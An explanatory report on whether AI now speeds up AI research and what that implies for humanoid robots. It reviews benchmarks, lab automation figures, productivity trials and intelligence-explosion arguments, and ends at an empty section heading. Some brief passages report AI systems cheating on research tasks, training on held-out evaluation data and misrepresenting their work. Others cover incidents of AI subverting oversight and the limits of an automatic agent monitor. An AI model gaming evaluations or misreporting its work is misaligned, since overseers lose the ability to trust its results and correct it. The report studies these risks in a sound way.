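# Humanoid assistants and AI-assisted AI research: how fast is progress, and is it accelerating?

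## What is being claimed about humanoid assistants and exponential progress?

A humanoid assistant is a roughly human-shaped robot that does varied useful work for people, at home or at a workplace, without a human steering it. Several companies make or plan humanoid robots, including the American carmaker Tesla, with its Optimus robot, and the Chinese firm Unitree. People who expect capable ones soon often point to the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole. They argue that because AI now helps engineers build better AI, it will improve exponentially or faster, and robots will improve along with it.

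Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, summarized the claim in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Musk said a robot's usefulness is roughly the product of three things, each growing exponentially: digital intelligence, AI chip capability, and electromechanical dexterity. He said robots would then start to build robots, and he called the result "a supernova".

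Three exponentials multiplied together make another exponential, so the growth rate stays constant. If each of the three doubled every year, their product would grow eightfold a year, doubling every four months, but it would never grow faster than that. Robots that build robots do not change this by themselves. If a thousand robots can make another thousand in a year, their number doubles yearly. Multiplying the three also overstates the progress of a robot with one weak part. A robot that cannot hold a knife will not cook twice as well with twice the chips, and Musk considers the hand harder than all the rest of the robot's electromechanics put together.

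### The argument as a chain

Laid out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. AI speeds up AI research, meaning all the work of making better AI systems: ideas, code, experiments, data and training.
2. The speed-up compounds, because each better AI system speeds up the next round of research still more.
3. General AI capability therefore rises ever faster.
4. That capability carries over to robots.
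5. So humanoid assistants are near.

Each link can fail even if the ones before it hold. AI might write far more code without helping anyone find better ideas, in which case research would hardly speed up. Or it might give research a single large boost. If new tools made research twice as fast and then stopped improving, progress would stay at about double its old speed instead of continuing to accelerate.

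Even a compounding speed-up could be limited to some capabilities. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that matter for the wider economy. In their models, narrow capabilities can improve rapidly while broad ones lag.

Extending progress from software to robots has its own difficulties. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better computing hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They also expect some fields, such as biology, to depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Housework looks more like biology than coding in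 this respect. When Patel objected that Tesla could not gather robot data the way it had gathered driving data, Musk agreed that this was "an important limitation". Tesla will soon have ten million cars on the road but has no comparable fleet of robots. Musk's remedy is an "Optimus Academy" in which at least 10,000 robots, perhaps 20,000 to 30,000, practise tasks while millions of simulated robots do the same.

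The final step, making capable robots available to people, depends on factories and on the slow process of turning demonstrations into a service. Collison observed that self-driving cars gave compelling demonstrations ten years ago but that the services are only now scaling up.

If each of the five claims in this chain had, for illustration, an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. The chance of seeing humanoid assistants soon could be higher, because they could arrive even if the chain fails. AI might become able to run a good robot without any acceleration in progress, or robotics might produce one through its own data and engineering.

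### Five milestones that forecasts confuse

Calling humanoid assistants "near" means little unless the forecaster says what would count as arrival. In 2022, when Tesla showed an early Optimus, Musk said that people could probably buy one "within three to five years", or between 2025 and 2027. Fortune (2022) reported that robotics experts doubted Tesla was close to home robots that could make dinner, mow the lawn or keep watch on an aging grandmother. Musk and the experts could both be right, because a robot could go on sale before it can do these chores. Forecasts conflate at least five milestones: a first sale, work under teleoperation, unsupervised work in a fixed workplace, unsupervised work in an unfamiliar home, and mass ownership.

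A first sale requires only a buyer, who may want the robot for a laboratory or a stage. Unitree already sells humanoids, and Patel mentioned prices of about $6,000 and $13,000. Musk fairly replied that those robots lack the intelligence and dexterity planned for Optimus, so their sale is weak evidence that they are useful.

Teleoperation is the remote control of a robot by a person, in whole or in part. If a teleoperated robot can fold laundry, its hands, motors and cameras are good enough for the task, but this doesn't show whether software could control them. It also saves little labour while each robot needs its own operator. Videos seldom make clear whether a person is controlling the robot, so viewers can easily credit the machine with the operator's skill.

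Unsupervised work in a fixed workplace is much closer to what an assistant would do, but engineers can still choose the task, arrange the parts and keep bystanders away. Musk expects the first good uses to be operations that run around the clock. He guessed that the third version of Optimus could do 10–20% of the work people now do in a Tesla factory, but added "I'm not sure". Most people picture a humanoid assistant working in an unfamiliar home, where engineers can't control these conditions. The robot has never seen the kitchen, the owner has not arranged it for a robot, and a child or a dog may walk through at any moment.

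Mass ownership depends on price and production as well as skill. Musk thinks the third version of Optimus is suited to production of about a million a year, and he would want a fourth version before increasing production to ten million. A company making a million robots a year would take 100 years to make 100 million.

### Linear, exponential and accelerating growth

In mathematics, exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, so the doubling time never changes. In everyday speech, "exponential" means "very fast". Linear growth adds the same amount each period. In accelerating growth, which many writers call super-exponential, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

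| Kind of growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 1 each year) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | gets longer |
| Exponential (×2 each year) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | always 12 months |
| Accelerating (×2, then ×3, ×4, ×5) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | falls from 12 months to about 5 |

After one year the three rows agree exactly, so a short record isn't enough to tell them apart. Even a long record can mislead about the future, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential before it flattens. Ord (2026) extends this warning to accelerating growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. An accelerating curve may also fit the data well for a while before growth runs into a limit. Musk expects Optimus production to follow an S-curve, with a slow start because Tesla has no existing suppliers for the parts.

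Claims of exponential growth can also be about a business rather than what robots can do. *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025) reports that Musk was counting on exponential growth of self-driving cars and humanoid robots to make Tesla the world's most valuable company. This is a claim about business growth, and a firm can double its output of robots every year without making them more capable.

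A common measure of progress in AI itself is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the best systems' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That is exponential growth, and for most of those years AI gave its makers little help. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 through 2024 and began to climb only in 2025. Lines of code are a crude measure and Anthropic is one company, but if AI had been driving the trend from the beginning, some sign of it should have appeared in the daily work of a leading laboratory.

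A second measure is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That averages about 2.5-fold a year, but two endpoints can't show whether the rate held steady, and the last part of the period includes years in which AI did help.

Growing inputs can explain such trends even if AI isn't speeding up AI research. Companies kept adding chips, money and researchers, and steady progress in older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, has also required ever more research effort. So an exponential trend doesn't prove that AI is improving AI. A strong feedback loop would make the doubling time shrink.

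The doubling time of the time horizon has been shrinking. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic put the recent figure at roughly four months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

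Such estimates need many models. Anthropic illustrates the acceleration with three of its own models, which could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. Task length rose 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so these three examples alone suggest a slowdown.

A shorter doubling time is also not enough to establish its cause, since a burst of spending on chips or a new training method could produce one too. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as dramatic only if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automated research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause. An unchanged doubling time doesn't rule out real help from AI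 either, since that help might only be offsetting a slowdown in the supply of chips.

### Good's argument of 1965

The idea that AI could improve itself explosively goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, who published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, according to his author's note, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

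Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks such dates, lists that forecast as wrong.

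The premises don't justify "unquestionably". Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50% better, which designs one 25% better, then 12.5%, and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than about 2.4 times as good as the first. Cunningham and colleagues make the more general objection that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short. Even if each machine is 50% better than the last and a new one arrives every year, growth is only exponential. For the growth rate to rise, the gains must get bigger or the intervals shorter, and Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the intervals shrink rapidly towards zero.

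Good also started from a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual task. The argument here starts earlier, with AI that does part of the research while people do the rest. It extends to robots that must pick things up, and Good's three steps imply nothing about that physical ability.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means now

Good's idea is now also called recursive self-improvement, a term the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized in the 2000s. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's account of a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. Writers now apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to whole companies and their research, and disagree widely about what qualifies.

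Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement is among the loosest. It includes cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has been under way since at least 2016, when researchers were already using AI to find better training methods.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert sets three conditions: the self-improvement loop must be closed, so that models keep producing further models; each round must bring bigger gains than the last; and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency to friction. Lambert doubts that AI development will meet these conditions and expects "lossy" self-improvement, with a trend that looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

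Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had described Anthropic as seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI contributing to faster AI research. It also reported that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, saw a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up of the laboratories' productivity.

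These definitions can't be ranked from weak to strong, because automation and acceleration can occur separately. An AI system could design its successor with no human help and still make slow progress if good ideas had become rare enough, and progress could accelerate sharply with people still in charge of every project. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore sets the threshold at the point where self-improvement begins to amplify itself, which happens once a gain in AI's research ability raises productivity enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress. Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar line but drop the disputed term, asking whether AI progress shows "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They roughly estimated in September 2026 that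 the feedback was not yet strong enough for this, though it seemed to be strengthening.

The term "intelligence explosion" has also taken on different meanings. Chan and colleagues use it to mean compressing years of AI progress into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord is not sure anyone in the field literally expects the latter.

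With so many meanings in use, a speaker can prove a claim in one sense and then draw a conclusion that requires another. That AI writes most of a laboratory's code is good evidence of feedback in Ord's sense. But it is poor evidence of an acceleration that sustains itself and reaches well beyond coding, which a forecast of household robots needs if it relies on runaway progress. Two writers of the METR note that accompanied the economics paper, who also co-wrote the paper, could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but they said the most uncertain relationship involved was the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

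## How much AI research can AI systems do?

How much AI systems speed up AI research depends first on how much of the research they can do. Suppose a researcher wonders whether a language model would reason better if its training data contained more mathematics. To find out, the researcher designs an experiment, such as training two small models on different mixes of data, then writes the code, runs it, interprets the results and decides what to do next. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at leading laboratories and helping to run many of the experiments. They could also match good researchers at designing experiments when a clear score measured success. People still set the research priorities and were better than AI systems at judging which results to trust.

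### Writing the code

AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other step. Chan and colleagues report that the share of lines merged into Anthropic's production code that company records attribute to Claude rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because the records omit some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Company leaders' estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code.

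Coding is only one step in research, so the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much of the research it does. That share can mislead even about coding. If an engineer still writes the usual 100 lines a day, and an AI system adds 400 lines of charts and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before, AI's share of the code is 80%, but it has taken over none of the engineer's old work. This does happen to some extent. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work done with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would have done otherwise.

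A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same point about code that takes little effort to produce. It predicted that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would become much less than ten times as productive, and guessed that their productivity would less than double. The share of code that AI writes can also understate its contribution, since a bug that takes days to find may need only a one-line fix.

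Code quality matters too. Anthropic says good code must work, and other engineers must be able to understand it and build on it. Automated tests mostly check whether it works. In SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, a model gets a real bug report and must write a change that passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to near-perfect in two years. But a March 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues is titled *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and "main" is the project's official version. Chan and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt that benchmark success always makes people more productive.

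The study casts more doubt on benchmark scores than on Anthropic's 80% figure, which counts only code the company merged. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

### Running experiments

Large AI experiments run on many machines and can fail in obscure ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes growing use of agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) for technical help and for monitoring experiments. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

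At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude found the debugging setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

Companies pick their successes for such stories. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

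AI systems do particularly well when the only aim is to improve a number. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean real training runs could go 52 times faster.

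### Designing experiments and reading the results

In that exercise, the model has to find a faster way to do something it already knows how to do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can decide what to try by separating the thinking from the coding. The system under test proposes experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a second AI system, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

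Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, using the same chip and AI coder but without AI help designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

The main measure is how efficiently a model uses computing time compared with an expert. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so its true advantage over the best experts could be slight or more than fourfold. Its average attempt cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, including salary.

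Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved more at reaching a good result quickly than at producing a better final result.

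None of the models came up with a new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Some only tuned a known recipe, some combined known components and some changed a component's structure, but none contained an invented component. Neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts invented nothing either, so this result doesn't show that the models lack an ability humans have. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined components and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

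The experts interpreted their results more carefully than Claude Fable 5.1 did. In the strongest human attempts, the researcher first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, which makes it easier to mistake luck for progress.

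Models also benefit from having a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither fall was statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the human experts could see their scores. Still, researchers at the frontier usually have to build their own imperfect measure of progress, so the headline figure of 2.3 may overstate how good the best model would be at their work.

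### Deciding what to do next, and what to study at all

Anthropic tested how well Claude models decide what to do next in research, such as whether to repeat a failed experiment, change it or give up on the idea. The test used 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026. At each one, the researcher had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour. The models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025.

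Anthropic chose moments where the researcher could have done better. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, the two rates imply that a model would win half of all comparisons only if researchers could have done better in about two thirds of their decisions. The test is better evidence that Claude can catch a researcher's mistakes than that it could direct the research.

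Skill at choosing research questions is harder to test, because it may take years to find out whether a question was a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead tested whether models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Over 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and the estimated rate of agreement among people was 77%.

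People also found these choices difficult. Agreement among the researchers was just 53% before they discussed their disagreements and the team kept only strongly confident judgements. The model's weakness may therefore partly reflect how little researchers agree on what makes a good proposal. Even a perfect score would show only that a model shares their preferences, not that it can pick projects that succeed.

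AI systems look better at choosing between ideas when experiments can settle the choice. Chan and colleagues note that language models could in some situations predict more accurately than experts which research ideas would work (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025).

In practice, companies seldom let AI systems make the larger research decisions. OpenAI classified the text its coding agents produced between January and August 2026 by type of research work. The amount of text grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

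### Whole projects

A system that does well at separate research steps could still fail to complete a whole project. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested a whole project in April 2026 with their automated weak-to-strong researcher, which Anthropic calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. They asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other.

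The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of total work, using about $18,000 of computing. Two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents solved the problem as scored, but it was easier than the problem Anthropic cared about, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

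Lu and colleagues went further towards full automation in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in Nature in March 2026. Their system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues call it an early proof of concept. Workshops often accept preliminary work, however, and acceptance doesn't mean a finding is important enough to improve a leading model.

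Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built PostTrainBench to test agents on work closer to what AI labs do every day. It measures how well agents can automate post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one. Chan and colleagues cite it among the evidence that the best systems can now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023.

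Everyday work seems to require more than these tests do. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on real tasks from its own work (*Our latest work*). None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Cheating is another problem, and a result obtained by cheating can look like a discovery. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In TasteVal, the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking the results, which makes a method look better than it is. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the four leading models they singled out. They credit this partly to careful prompts and to tasks designed to leave little room for cheating, so a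 laboratory that writes its tasks in a hurry can't count on the same result.

### How much of the work AI leads

In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Chan and colleagues try to measure AI's part in all of the company's research, not just the coding. They report that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

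*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Claude studied how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude then rated the tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with AI working entirely alone. None of the work reached AL5. At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

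This measure is a better guide than the share of code AI writes, because it covers every kind of task that leaves a written record. It misses work that leaves none, such as a conversation that ends a failing project. Claude was also rating its own contribution, and the quarter of the work credited to it may not be the most important part.

The rise from 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how suddenly Claude improved. A task counts only once Claude goes from collaborating on it to leading it. If many tasks were just below that threshold in March, a modest improvement could have pushed them all past it at about the same time. A stricter definition can also give a much lower number. In the earlier survey, most Anthropic employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work to Claude.

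In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. This counts running time, so an agent that spends all day on a dead end counts as much as one that finds a better training method. OpenAI's data on human help are more informative. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

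METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews, supports a similar conclusion. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that AI mainly assists researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". This is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work if the most important parts are among the other 74%. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning in full because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

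### What companies should report

Better measurement would need several indicators, because any one of them can rise for the wrong reason. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track three matters:

| What to find out | Easier to collect | Harder to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is automating safety research as fast as research on capabilities | Tests of AI on research tasks; staff surveys | Randomised trials comparing people and AI |
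| Whether people can still oversee the research | AI's use in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; what AI systems have permission to do | Incidents in which AI subverts the process; reviews of how well past oversight worked |
| How much of the research AI has taken over | Number of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; capital's share of research spending | How researchers spend their time |

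Capital's share of research spending is the fraction spent on things such as computing rather than on people. If AI replaces researchers' labour, that share should rise, regardless of how much code anyone writes. It could also rise because chips have become more expensive or because the company wants larger experiments, so it is useful only alongside the other indicators.

Anthropic already publishes figures on automation, oversight and the use of computing power. On oversight, IT之家 reports that an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything dangerous, or that the monitor missed much of the dangerous behavior. A review of past incidents could help show which explanation is right.

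Companies have commercial reasons to keep some of these numbers secret. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore advise governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals in place of each company's figures. They single out four indicators for this reporting: AI's use in high-stakes decisions, incidents of subversion, the division of computing power, and capital's share of spending.

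## How much faster do researchers work with AI?

A claim that AI makes researchers "three times faster" could mean three things. One is the speed-up on a single task, such as writing a script in one hour instead of three. Another is the researcher speed-up, which covers all of a researcher's work, including parts that AI barely helps with, such as meetings. The third is the speed-up of AI progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power. The single-task speed-up is usually the largest and the easiest to measure, but even the people doing the task can badly misjudge it.

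### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

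Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

Fixing the tasks before the coin flip was an important strength of the design. Earlier workplace studies had found gains of 14–51%, but they counted lines of code or changes. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, for instance if a developer splits one change into two.

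The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers were wrong about whether AI helped, but they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual task times at about 0.6, both with and without AI.

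Screen recordings partly explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them, or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code and the AI's unreliability. They warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might have helped a lot. Much research code is new and short-lived, so the result may not have held inside an AI laboratory even in 2025.

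The slowdown is now only of historical interest because the models used are long out of date. But the gap of nearly 40 percentage points between the developers' perceived and actual change in speed is still relevant, since most later estimates rely on people's own impressions.

### Why METR could not repeat it

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals ran from a clear speed-up to a 9% slowdown, so neither result rules out zero effect.

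METR considers these numbers unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

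Holding back tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI cuts five of them to 12 minutes but does nothing for the other five. AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 11. If the developer keeps the five quick ones out of the trial, the remaining tasks will show no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more developers. Newer tools also made it hard to record how much time each task took, because a developer could set an agent to work on one task and turn to another while waiting.

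METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data indicate. A speedup is plausible, but the trial provides little evidence of its size. Developers' reluctance to give up AI is also weak evidence by itself, since many in the first trial kept using Cursor although it had slowed them down.

A better trial is possible, but each fix has a drawback. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments might persuade developers to comply. Assigning AI use by developer instead of by task would stop them from holding tasks back, but it would deter even more of the developers who depend on AI most.

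### From one task to a whole day's work

Even a perfect trial of this kind would not measure how much more a researcher gets done overall. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes instant, the other half of the work still takes as long as before, so total speed only doubles. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes a share *s* of the time and becomes *g* times faster, total speed rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*g*).

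| Coding's share of the work before AI | Coding 2× faster | Coding 4× faster | Coding 8× faster | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14× | 1.23× | 1.28× | 1.33× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.60× | 1.78× | 2× |
| 75% | 1.60× | 2.29× | 2.91× | 4× |
| 90% | 1.82× | 3.08× | 4.71× | 10× |

The share of working time spent on a task has to come from before AI arrived. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) raises the question of what changes if it is measured afterwards, and an example from METR (2026) shows that the difference is large. In the example, a researcher with AI spends four hours a day coding, at four times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same output would take 16 hours of coding and four of meetings, or 20 hours instead of eight. That looks like a 2.5-fold speed-up, which is above the maximum of two that a 50% coding share would allow.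 But coding would have made up 80% of those 20 hours. A researcher who spent half of the working day coding before AI would do that old work only 1.6 times as fast.

Whether 1.6 or 2.5 is closer to the truth depends on how much the extra code is worth. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who wrote four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a code change, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight code changes a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. If the engineer divides the time sensibly, the gain in value is between these two figures. In METR's example, where value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it is 41%.

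These figures are close together because AI only doubled the speed of one task. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the same calculation gives gains of 67% on the old work, 124% in value and 200% on the new work. The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) say that one of them began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. He had hardly built any such apps before, which suggests they were never worth much to him, even though doing months of work in minutes can feel like a huge gain in productivity.

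Measurements of time saved are best read as upper limits. METR studied 5,305 sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used an AI judge to estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then compared this with the time the staff spent. By this measure, individual staff members worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on these tasks. The judge usually gave longer estimates than people did for the same work. In a sample of one staff member's work, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that would not have been done without AI. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

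Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken one engineer working by hand. By these estimates, 41 core contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of manual work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% comes from only 101 working days, but the figure was about 1% in each of the next two quarters, so the rise in 2026 is probably real. The estimated time is only an upper limit on the time saved.

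### What staff report

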